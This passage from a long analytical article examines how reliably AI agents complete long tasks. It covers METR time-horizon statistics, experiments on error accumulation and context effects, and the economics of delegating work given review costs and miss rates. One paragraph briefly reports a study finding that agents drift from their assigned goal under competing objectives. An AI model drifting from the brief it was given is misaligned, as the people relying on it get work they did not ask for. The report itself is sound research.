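Succeeding twice in a row on a one-hour task is therefore as hard as succeeding once on a task of 2^(1/*w*) hours. For a constant hazard rate, that is two hours. If the hazard rate falls and *w* is 0.5, it is four hours, because the start of a task is the riskiest part and two runs have two starts. If the hazard rate rises and *w* is 2, it is about 1.4 hours. Someone with both the ordinary curve and the curve for two successes in a row can find *w* from the ratio of the task lengths at which the curves reach the same success rate, without knowing which tasks were hard.

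Merlet Echavarría (2026) did a similar calculation for four runs in *The reliability gap*, an October preprint whose results Zhao reports. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs was on average 2.33 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon in METR's first suite, and 2.39 times shorter in the enlarged one. A constant hazard rate would make it four times shorter, and a *w* of 0.6 about ten times. A logistic curve with a β of 0.8 would make it eight times shorter if tasks of equal length did not differ. In Zhao's model, the measured factors correspond to a *w* of about 1.6. Merlet Echavarría presents the result as a gap in reliability and draws no conclusion about hazard rates.

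Zhao's own estimates for two runs are in the same direction. A constant hazard rate predicts a factor of 2 between the two curves. For the five strongest models in the first suite, the estimated factor was between 1.2 and 1.35, and every 95% interval lay below 2. These estimates use only pairs of runs that METR started in separate batches. No interval lay entirely above 2 for any model in any analysis that Zhao treats as formal evidence, so none of these analyses supports a falling hazard rate.

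The evidence is weaker in the enlarged suite. Zhao had enough pairs of runs from separate batches for only five of the ten strongest models, and three of those five had intervals entirely below two. When Zhao used all pairs of runs, nine of the ten models had intervals entirely below two. But when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten did. Part of the apparent rise may come from METR's guesses at the length of the other tasks, although Zhao has not identified the cause.

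All of these estimates depend on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm, including that runs are independent once the difficulty of the task is fixed. Runs launched together may share a server problem, or the model may produce nearly the same output each time. Either would make the runs agree too often and make the hazard rate appear to rise. Zhao used separate batches to guard against this and found no clear excess of agreement within batches, but in simulations with a real excess correlation of 0.1, the check detected it only 5 to 13% of the time.

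The spread of difficulty also has to be the same for short tasks as for long ones. Nguyen and Fithian don't assume this in their statistical model, which lets the spread vary with length. METR's choice of which tasks to rerun must not have distorted the sample, and the success rates have to follow a logistic curve, which METR chose for convenience.

An estimate of *w* describes what happens during a task only if a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. METR never observed the same task at two lengths, so it has no data on this. If the assumption is false, a *w* above 1 means only that the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time people need to complete them. Debugging a large program might be like that, since the agent has more files to keep track of as well as more steps to take. Experiments that lengthen the same task can distinguish between these explanations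 of why agents fail.

Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint. AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, which Zhao reports having checked. The relation between one run and two can be checked by hand, but the estimates depend on the code as well as the assumptions. The paper's negative result is more secure than its estimates. Neither Hamilton's fits nor the repeated runs show that an agent becomes safer to leave alone once it has completed the early part of a task.

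### An 80% horizon for which task?

Differences between tasks also make the 80% horizon ambiguous. Moss (2026) describes two meanings in a LessWrong post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. The *typical* 80% horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. The *marginal* 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a random task of that length. The marginal horizon is shorter because, at high success rates, a hard task lowers the average by more than an easy one can raise it. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on the average task can do at most 10 percentage points better on an easier task, but up to 90 points worse on a harder one.

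Moss fitted a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. The typical and marginal horizons were the same at 50% reliability, but at 80% the typical horizon was longer by about a factor of ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 80%, the typical horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one 0.8 minutes, while METR's figure was about 15 minutes. Moss initially concluded that METR reported something close to the typical horizon, and so overstated what agents can do at 80% reliability by a factor of ten.

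Thomas Kwa of METR disagreed in the comments. METR fits its curve to every run on every task, so the hard tasks at each length pull the curve down, and the result should be closer to the marginal horizon. For the newest model then in Moss's analysis, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, the typical horizon was around 110 minutes, METR's horizon was 42 minutes and Moss's marginal horizon was five minutes. Moss conceded that METR's figure was not the typical horizon, but doubted that it was the marginal horizon either, because METR never explicitly averages over differences in difficulty.

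Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model and also computed the marginal horizon. His 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's, though mostly within the uncertainty. He suspected the difference came from tasks whose human time METR had only estimated. A bad estimate makes a task look unusually hard or easy for its length, and Moss's model treats that error as a real difference between tasks. Barry had measured the spread using only tasks on which METR had timed people.

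Barry's explanation is plausible, and it suggests that Moss's five minutes is too low. But the 80% horizon, which METR publishes for every new agent, is still very uncertain. Analyses that aim at the same quantity, the success rate on a random task, put the horizon anywhere from about an eighth of METR's figure to twice it. Moss thought the public data were too sparse to settle the matter and that an analyst's prior assumptions mostly determine the answer.

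The marginal horizon is the right one for an engineer who can't tell whether the agent is familiar with the kind of task she is handing over. If she knows that it has handled similar tasks before, its chance of success may be much better than the average for that length, and if the task is of an unfamiliar kind, its chance may be much worse.

### High reliability with a 16-hour horizon

The table shows what the three curves imply for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the lower bound METR gave for Claude Mythos Preview. The logistic column uses a β of 0.8, which is close to Zhao's estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the enlarged suite. The Weibull column uses a κ of 0.6.

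| Required success rate | Constant hazard rate | Logistic, β = 0.8 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 62 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 95% | 71 minutes | 24 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 3 minutes | 50 seconds |

At 80% reliability, the longest and shortest horizons from the three curves differ by a factor of about two, which is no larger than the error METR has usually reported for the 50% horizon. At 95% they differ by a factor of nearly six, and at 99% by a factor of 17. An engineer who can accept one failure in five would hand over between two and five hours of work on any of the three curves. If she can accept only one failure in a hundred, she would hand over a quarter of an hour of work on the curve with the longest horizon and less than a minute on the one with the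 shortest.

Even the gap between the logistic and Weibull estimates of the 99% horizon is uncertain. In the table, the Weibull horizon is a little over a quarter of the logistic one, while Ord puts it at a twentieth. The ratio depends on the steepness of both curves, and small changes in steepness have large effects at success rates this far from 50%.

Zhao's estimates of the steepness β for the ten strongest models in the enlarged suite range from about 1 for Gemini 3 Pro to about 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. With a 16-hour horizon, a β of 1 would give an 80% horizon of about four hours and a 99% horizon of ten minutes, while a β of 0.6 would give 1.6 hours and half a minute. So even on the logistic curve, the 99% horizon varies about twentyfold with β. Much of the variation in β may be noise, as METR's test of a shared steepness suggested. But a shared value is still an average over agents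 with very different records, and nobody has checked it at 99%.

Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between about two and 30 minutes makes matters worse, because many of the 95% and 99% horizons in the table fall inside it. If an agent's success rate is nearly the same on a three-minute task as on a 25-minute one, a tiny change in the required success rate could move the horizon from three minutes to 25, or back. This is an extrapolation, since Nguyen and Fithian scored their horizons at 50% and 80%, but it suggests that a horizon in minutes is a poor summary at higher success rates.

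All three curves also rise to 100% as tasks get shorter. Hamilton objects that even the best systems make some random errors on easy tasks. If an agent misreads one brief in fifty however short the task is, cutting the work into smaller pieces will never get it to 99%. The 14 minutes, three minutes and 50 seconds in the bottom row would then all be overestimates.

METR's 50% horizons are much less sensitive to these choices, because every curve has to pass near the same results in the middle. Mahendrakar's *Three hazards under one horizon* (2026), another preprint that Zhao discusses, states in its full title that the trend at 50% barely depends on which account of failure is right, but that "every high-reliability forecast does".

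## Why agents fail more often on longer tasks

METR never gave an agent the same task at two lengths, so its data can't show what goes wrong during a task. Other researchers have separated length from difficulty by adding steps of the same kind to a task, or by scoring every step of a run as well as the result.

These experiments use artificial tasks, such as adding up numbers or keeping a ledger, in which every step is easy and a program can check it. People don't need agents for such work, and most of the models were small or are now out of date. The mechanisms are more likely than the exact figures to apply to today's agents.

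### Slips on easy steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had the dictionary throughout and didn't have to plan anything, so any mistake came from carrying out the steps.

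In one experiment, seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had to answer directly, without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake, which works out to an average of at least one mistake every 22 turns. The same models were almost perfect when they only had to look up words or add pairs of numbers. The difficulty came from doing both while keeping a running total.

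Models that reason at length before answering handled much longer tasks. When Sinha and colleagues put all the words in a single request, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 of them with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Large models that answered without reasoning could add up no more than six.

If errors were independent, accuracy would fall exponentially with the number of steps. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, using GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two versions of Gemini 2.5 without tools. The models had to replace every letter of a string with the next one in the alphabet, add long numbers, or multiply strings of operators from quantum mechanics. The researchers usually set 100 problems at each length and counted an answer as correct only if all of it was right.

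The formula for independent errors failed on all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed close to perfect on short strings and then fell faster than the formula allows, a pattern that Hou and colleagues call an accuracy cliff. The length at which half the answers were right ranged from 7 steps to 344. They describe the cliff with the formula

S(*N*) = e^(−ε*N* × *a*^(*N*−1)),

where ε is the error rate on a single step and *a* is the factor by which each extra step raises that rate. When *a* is 1, errors are independent. The fitted values of *a* were between 1.003 and 1.10, which looks harmless, but at 1.01 the error rate per step is already 2.7 times as high in a 100-step string as in a single step.

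Several other curves with a similar bend fitted about as well. The Weibull curve, which Hamilton also fitted to METR's data, was the best on 14 of the 19 combinations, but here κ has to be above 1, whereas in Hamilton's fit it was below 1.

Hou and colleagues scored whole answers, so their curves don't show whether the later steps fail more often or whether a longer string makes every step harder, including the first. Running out of room for text can't be the main cause, because the cliffs came at a few hundred steps at most and these models can read texts hundreds of times longer. Hou and colleagues reproduced the cliff with a model from physics in which errors at different positions affect one another, but that model assumes the acceleration, and they say the real mechanism is unknown. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose that small errors accumulate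 in a model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier part of the text affects the next word, until they cross a threshold and the model produces a wrong word. Their two-parameter formula matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on various repetitive tasks, with some deviations.

### A claimed geometric law

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that success falls according to a "geometric law". This is the formula for independent errors, in which the chance of completing a task of *H* steps is *r*^*H*, where *r* is the chance of getting one step right. Mittal analysed 10,664 runs by nine models on four artificial tasks. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, a geometric curve fitted better than both alternatives, a threshold and a straight line.

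Mittal reports an average *r* of 0.61 and uses it to project success rates of 42% on eight-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks. But with that *r*, the law gives 0.61⁸, or about 2%, at eight steps and practically zero at 100. A rate of 42% at eight steps would need an *r* of about 0.90, and 24% at 100 steps would need almost 0.99.

Mittal doesn't explain the discrepancy. The most likely explanation is that the projections are averages over models and tasks with very different values of *r*. Suppose one agent has an *r* of 0.99 and another 0.23, which average 0.61. At eight steps, the first succeeds 92% of the time and the second almost never, so the average success rate is 46%. At 100 steps, the average is 18%. These averages are close to Mittal's figures, but neither agent succeeds at those rates. The same kind of averaging can make the hazard rate in METR's data appear to fall.

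The geometric law also fits poorly on the only task in which the agents had to choose their own actions, which was to follow a hidden chain of links one tool call at a time. Under this law, the success rate at 16 steps should be the square of the rate at eight. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time at eight steps, so its predicted rate at 16 was 76%, but its actual rate was 13%. Llama-3.3-70B's rate fell from 67% to zero, instead of the predicted 45%. Each rate seems to come from only about 15 runs, but chance is unlikely to explain drops this large, and they look more sudden than a geometric decline.

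Mittal's data show steep declines on longer tasks in models that are mostly small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Mittal writes that every model fell from near-perfect success to near zero within 16 steps, but two of the nine were already at 20% or below at two steps, and a third model did better at 16 steps than at four. Accuracy also fell within long runs, from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. The data therefore don't support a single reliability figure for predicting how an agent will do on a longer task.

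### Mistakes that cause more mistakes

In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, too, the models became less accurate as the turns went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so carrying forward an old error doesn't by itself explain the decline. Either the growing text or the models' own earlier mistakes were confusing them.

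To find out which, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the past answers were all correct, the smaller models still did worse than in the first turn, but models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Errors in the past answers lowered accuracy in models of every size, and more errors lowered it further. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suspect it comes from training, since language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after a series of mistakes another mistake is likely.

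Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were equally accurate at turn 100 whether all or none of their previous answers were wrong. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers, or because reinforcement learning had trained them to succeed at tasks and not merely to continue text. Most agents now reason this way, so this simple form of self-conditioning may matter less than it did.

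Something like it does appear in agents, though. Sinha and colleagues went through failed runs that other researchers had annotated and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. From the annotations, they roughly estimated that this happened in 20% of the failures on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, 33% on the online shopping benchmark WebShop, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text. An agent that repeats a useless search may be copying its own past behaviour, or it may just have nothing better to try.

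A mistake can also spoil the results of later steps that the agent carries out correctly. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, a ledger of 400 records, one at a time. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had seen so far, the record's code in capital letters, the sum of two numbers and a copy of a random string. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. Serval scored each part of every answer separately.

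In one experiment, Serval added ten to the count in one of the model's own past answers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When Serval put the true count before each later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs. Similarly, an agent that wrote down the wrong date format at the start of a database migration could repeat the error in every later table.

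### Crowded context

A model's *context* is the text it reads before it produces its next output. An agent's context includes the brief, its own earlier steps and everything its tools have returned, so it grows as the task goes on.

Without irrelevant text in its input, Serval's model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps on either of the two computers used. When a block of irrelevant text came before every record, the model lost count in all 20 runs on both computers, and on one of them 63% of the lines had the wrong count. The irrelevant text had no clear effect on how accurately the model copied codes and added numbers. On that same computer, its error rate for those tasks was 0.6% with the text and 0.8% without it.

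Adding useful text also caused errors. A list of the codes already seen cut duplicate errors by about three quarters on one computer, but it too made the model lose count in every run. Repeating the rules before each record was no better, since all eight runs on that computer then contained a duplicate error within the first 25 steps. A system that keeps adding notes and search results to an agent's context may therefore improve one part of the job while making another fail, and a score for the whole task would not show this.

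A reminder of the true count before every message prevented all counting errors over 200 steps, even with the irrelevant text in place. Without the reminders, 15 of 20 runs lost count, and neutral text of the same length did not help. A single reminder after the first error kept the count right to the end in only four of 15 runs. Serval's own program supplied the correct count, but a real agent would need its own source, such as a script that counts the converted records.

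Agents keep track of some kinds of information more easily than others. Sinha's models lost a running total within 15 turns, whereas Serval's model only had to add one to a number it had just written. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that three models could count only 89, 115 and 352 identical items, but did several times better on long tasks where they could put an intermediate result into words at every step. This suggests that agents do better when they write down their progress, provided they record it correctly.

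Models can also become less reliable when their context contains more instructions. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA on copying a text while applying a list of replacement rules. The models did worse as the number of instructions grew.

Experiments on removing old text from an agent's context appear to conflict, but they removed different kinds of text. Gemma3 12B lasted longer the fewer recent turns Sinha and colleagues let it see. Their task needs only the latest total, so the deleted turns contained nothing useful and possibly some old mistakes. In Mittal's experiment, shortening the history made success fall faster as steps were added, and Mittal concluded that the number of steps, not the length of the context, makes agents fail. But the shortened history also left out earlier work that, by Mittal's own account,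 the models relied on. The result shows that deleting text an agent needs can hurt it, not that a long context is harmless.

### Later steps that are harder

In Serval's ledger, the chance of a duplicate error was about 0.2% per step in the first 200 steps and 1.1% after that, but the model did not get worse on comparable records. When a code had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second.

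The extra errors came from records that were harder to judge. Only late in the ledger can a code reappear 150 or 300 steps after it was first seen, and the model missed 28 of those 160 duplicates. It also wrongly reported new codes as duplicates 39 times in the second half and once in the first, perhaps because there were more old codes to confuse them with. Serval's design can't separate the effect of the number of codes in memory from the effects of text length or elapsed time, but it shows that later steps can be harder even when every step looks the same. The effect is probably stronger in a large programming project, since every change has to fit with all the earlier ones.

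Larger models made duplicate errors less often. After step 173, Qwen3-14B made them at about an eighth of the 8B model's rate, and Qwen3-32B at about 1/28. The 32B model also tended to fail early or not at all: five of its 20 runs had an error within 25 steps, and six had none in 400. This tendency to fail early or not at all didn't survive Serval's strictest statistical correction, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds, early steps without errors would be a better sign that the rest of the run will go well for a strong model than for a weak one.

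Longer tasks may also vary more than short ones. In the experiment with replacement rules, adding instructions lowered the average and also changed how much the requests varied in difficulty. Zhao's estimates of *w* assume that this variation is the same at every length. A list of rules isn't the same as hours of human work, but the result is a reason to doubt that assumption.

### Drifting and getting stuck

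An agent can also drift from the brief while carrying out its steps competently. The evidence for drift is thinner than for the other mechanisms. Serval cites a 2025 study by Arike and colleagues, which found that agents drift from their goal under pressure from competing objectives, but the study scored whole runs rather than steps. The running total and the ledger can't show drift, because the model only has to apply the same rule repeatedly.

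Researchers know more about agents that don't notice they are stuck. For METR's original paper, Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and assigned one cause to each failure.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated actions that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoned the task or submitted without checking | 8 | 16 |
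| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4's most common failure was repeating the same broken command, which was one of o1's rarest. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting too early, often before it had looked at all the relevant files. Because o1 passed more of the easy tasks, its failures were on harder tasks than GPT-4's, so the two sets of failures are not quite comparable. Both models are far behind current agents, but the failed runs from 2026 in Wang and colleagues' study suggest that agents still often miss signs of trouble.

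Kwa and colleagues also found that agents struggled when they got no feedback on whether they were right. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length involved guessing a hidden function when each test of a guess carried a penalty. Agents also seldom looked for information before acting. In one task they had a file explaining how to use a programming interface, but they typically guessed the commands and opened the file only after getting an error message. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear feedback or a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, the average success rate was about eight percentage points lower for each additional feature.

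### Recovery

Sinha and Hou counted a run as a failure as soon as it contained one mistake, and their models had no tools with which to find it. An agent that writes code can run the code, read the error message and try again. Suppose it makes an error in 1% of its steps but catches and repairs a share *c* of those errors before they do any harm. Its chance of success over *N* steps is then

(1 − 0.01 × (1 − *c*))^*N*.

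Over 100 steps, the agent succeeds 37% of the time if it repairs none of its errors, 61% if it repairs half and 90% if it repairs nine out of ten. Repairing nine out of ten errors has the same effect as making a tenth as many. The formula assumes that repairs take no extra steps and never introduce new errors, so the real gain is smaller, but with recovery, success can still fall much more slowly than errors accumulate.

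Kwa and colleagues think one of the main reasons time horizons have lengthened is that models have become better at adapting to their mistakes. In one debugging task, GPT-4 Turbo put a backslash in the wrong place in a Python file and tried many times to fix it before giving up. A later model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, put its code in the wrong place and made several bad edits, then rewrote the whole file and solved the problem.

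Models recover from mistakes much less reliably when they have to find them on their own. Sinha and colleagues told their models to recheck the running total every turn. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks used so much text that the models ran out of context sooner. The Qwen3 models with reasoning gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Serval's model did not correct its count until it was given the true one.

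Whether an agent succeeds at a long task therefore depends a good deal on how quickly mistakes show up in the work itself. Programming suits agents well in this respect because tests are easy to run and error messages are specific. A market analysis has no equivalent of a failing test, so a wrong assumption on the first page can go unnoticed through the rest of the report.

Recovery also requires the mistake to be reversible. Kwa and colleagues note that very few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake, apart from submitting an answer too early, so METR's success rates include many runs in which an agent made a mistake and then fixed it.

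## How reliable an agent must be before a task is worth handing over

Whether a success rate of 50%, 84% or 99% is good enough depends on what happens when the agent fails. In the simplest case the person catches every failure and then does the task by hand, so a failure costs only time. Let *t* be the time the task takes by hand, *b* the time to write the brief, *v* the time to review the result and *S* the agent's success rate. The person spends *b* + *v* in every case and *t* as well when the agent fails, which on average comes to

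*b* + *v* + (1 − *S*)*t*.

That is less than *t* when

*S* > (*b* + *v*)/*t*.

Handing over a four-hour task that takes 15 minutes to brief and 30 minutes to review saves time on average if the agent succeeds more than 19% of the time (45 minutes out of 240). An agent that succeeds half the time would cut the person's average time from four hours to two and three quarters. An agent can therefore be useful on tasks at its 50% horizon and on somewhat longer ones, provided the brief is short and the person can recognise a bad result.

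The same 45 minutes of overhead matter much more for a short task. A one-hour task is worth handing over only if the agent succeeds more than 75% of the time, and a 45-minute task isn't worth handing over even if the agent always succeeds.

The rule leaves out the agent's running time, because the person can do something else in the meantime. It also assumes that a failed attempt neither reduces nor adds to the remaining work. But a failed attempt may leave a half-working program that shortens the job, or a tangled one that takes longer to sort out than starting again. Thomas Kwa, in METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, expects tangled failures to become a bigger problem. An agent with twice the horizon may need half as many interventions, but its failures will probably be more complicated, so each intervention will take more work.

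### What briefing and checking cost

The best measurements of review time outside software come from OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals from 44 occupations turned their own work into test tasks, each ending in a product such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the models' versions with a human expert's, without being told which was which. On the 220 tasks compared, experts took 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's version, or 27% as long.

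Patwardhan and colleagues used these times to calculate what an expert gains by letting a model try once, reviewing the result and doing the task by hand if it isn't good enough. Their formula is the break-even rule above, with the model's running time in place of the brief.

| Model | Share of tasks on which it beat the expert | Speed compared with the expert working alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 times |
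| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 times |

A model must succeed a little more than 27% of the time to save an expert time. GPT-4o fell short of that, so an expert who relied on it would lose time, even though it produced its version 327 times faster than a person. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than a person, but review and rework reduced the gain to about 44 minutes on a task of nearly seven hours. Newer models have overtaken all four models, and a higher success rate would raise the gain. But unless review took less time, even a model that never failed could make the expert at most about 3.7 times faster.

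These calculations use a high standard, counting a model's version as a success only if it beats the expert's. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 results that had lost, they most often judged them acceptable but weaker. Only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert accepted everything usable, at most about 18% of the tasks would need redoing, and the speedup would rise from 1.12 to about 2.2. The success rate in the break-even rule therefore depends on the person's standard as well as on the agent.

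An expert could also keep asking for new versions until one was good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate a speedup of 1.39 for GPT-5 this way, assuming each attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. They consider this assumption pessimistic, because a person would correct the instructions after each failure. Without corrections it is probably optimistic, since agents that failed a task once in METR's repeated runs tended to fail it again.

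The GDPval figures leave out the time it takes to write the brief, which can be considerable. Each task went through about five human reviews before it was given to any model. In a separate experiment, the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length, removing hints about where to find data or how to format the result, and GPT-5 did worse. A shorter brief can therefore reduce *b*, but it also lowers *S*.

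People also judge these trade-offs badly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, in projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed. Someone who estimates *b*, *v* and *S* from memory could therefore easily conclude that delegation is worthwhile when it isn't.

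The tools in that trial date from early 2025, and programmers mostly used them inside a code editor rather than handing over whole pieces of work. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools and 57 programmers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial were 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the 47 new recruits were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

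METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Others worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to report how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. The results fit either a modest or a large gain, so they don't determine *b* + *v*.

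### Who does the checking

The break-even rule assumes that the same person writes the brief, reviews the result and gains the time saved. In a company, the programmer who hands work to an agent saves the time, but a colleague often does the review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it goes in.

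The company reached the goal in the tenth month, when developers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so the load on each one doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. AI reviewers covered about 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%.

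He and colleagues also found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than other changes by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. The AI-written changes went through no more rounds of revision. However, the company assigns the "AI-written" label itself, and those changes may have been harder in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

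Lighter reviewing did not visibly damage the software. Developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that many defects never lead to a reversal and that the AI-written changes may have been the safer ones. The data come from one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI tools and set no limit on its spending on them.

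The company's experience means that *v* in the break-even rule isn't fixed. A reviewer with twice as many changes to check can either let them wait or spend less time on each, which lowers *v* and probably raises the miss rate. An engineer who counts only her own hours will then hand over more work than is good for the company. But if a colleague would have reviewed the work anyway, *v* should include only the extra time it takes to check an agent's version, which makes more work worth handing over. Patwardhan and colleagues did not make this correction, so their speedups are too low for such work.

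The agent's own cost matters much less. By April 2026, developers at the company were each using about $856 worth of Claude Code a month and opening about 44 pull requests, or roughly $19 per pull request. That is probably less than an engineer earns in an hour, although it is more than ten times the figure nine months earlier.

### Mistakes that get past the check

A mistake that the reviewer misses can cost far more than doing the task again. Let *m* be the miss rate, the share of wrong results that the check fails to catch, and let *D* be the loss from accepting one, in hours of work. If the engineer who is moving customer records accepts a conversion program that garbles some of the addresses, *D* includes finding the fault weeks later, repairing the records and dealing with the customers. With *F* = 1 − *S* as the agent's failure rate, the average cost of handing over the task is

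*b* + *v* + *F* × ((1 − *m*)*t* + *mD*),

so it saves time when

*F* < (*t* − *b* − *v*)/((1 − *m*)*t* + *mD*).

Suppose that, for the same four-hour task, the check misses 20% of wrong results and each missed one causes a loss of 100 hours. The agent can then fail at most 3.25/23.2, or 14%, of the time, so the required success rate rises from 19% to 86%. An agent with a 16-hour horizon and a constant hazard rate falls just short, completing 84% of four-hour tasks. On the logistic and Weibull curves it completes about 75% and 74%, and the task is then worth handing over only if the check misses fewer than one in ten wrong results.

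The next table gives the required success rate for other miss rates and losses, still for a four-hour task with 45 minutes of briefing and review.

| Miss rate | Loss of 10 hours | Loss of 100 hours | Loss of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 34% | 77% |
| 5% | 24% | 63% | 94% |
| 20% | 38% | 86% | 98.4% |
| 50% | 54% | 94% | 99.4% |

The same agent can be far more reliable than one four-hour task requires and not nearly reliable enough for another. In a note for METR, Kwa mentions that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, because reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify. If checking misses 20% of the agent's mistakes, a four-hour task needs a 98% success rate when each accepted mistake wastes about 800 hours.

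Shortening the task doesn't necessarily help, because the time saved shrinks along with the risk. The following table keeps the 45 minutes of overhead and the 20% miss rate. It compares the success rate each task requires with the rate the agent with a 16-hour horizon achieves, assuming a constant hazard rate.

| Length of the task | Agent's success rate | Required if a missed mistake costs 100 hours | Required if it costs 50 hours |
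|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| 2 hours | 92% | 94% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 86% | 75% |
| 8 hours | 71% | 73% | 56% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 54% | 33% |

If a missed mistake causes a loss of 100 hours, the agent is slightly too unreliable for tasks of any length. If the loss is 50 hours, every task of two hours or more is worth handing over. Doubling the agent's horizon to 32 hours or halving the miss rate to 10% would have the same effect as halving the loss. How much a person can sensibly delegate therefore depends as much on how often mistakes are caught and how much damage they do as on the agent, and the person often has more control over the first two. The lower rows of the table make long tasks look better than they are, because nobody can review 16 hours of work in 30 minutes as thoroughly as four hours of work, and a mistake in a larger piece usually does more damage.

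The success rates required in the lower rows also look surprisingly low. A rate of 33% or 54% is enough for a 16-hour task because the person saves so much time when the agent succeeds. Handing over the task then beats doing all of it by hand, but a 16-hour piece isn't necessarily the best choice.

So far the comparison has assumed that the person never makes mistakes. If an engineer working alone would leave an unnoticed mistake in 2% of such tasks, and each mistake loses 100 hours, a four-hour task done by hand takes six hours on average once those losses are counted. This lowers the required success rate in the main example from 86% to 79%, and the agent becomes worth using if its hazard rate is constant. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the possibility that the human version is bad. Neither correction is small, so a rule that demands perfection only from the agent can waste a lot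 of time.

By the same formula, a review is worth doing when it takes less time, *v*, than it saves on average, *F* × (1 − *m*) × (*D* − *t*). That average is the share of results in which the reviewer catches a mistake, multiplied by the time each catch saves. In the main example, half an hour of review saves about 12 hours. If a mistake took only six hours to fix later, the same review would save about 15 minutes, and the engineer would do better to skip it.

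### How often checks miss

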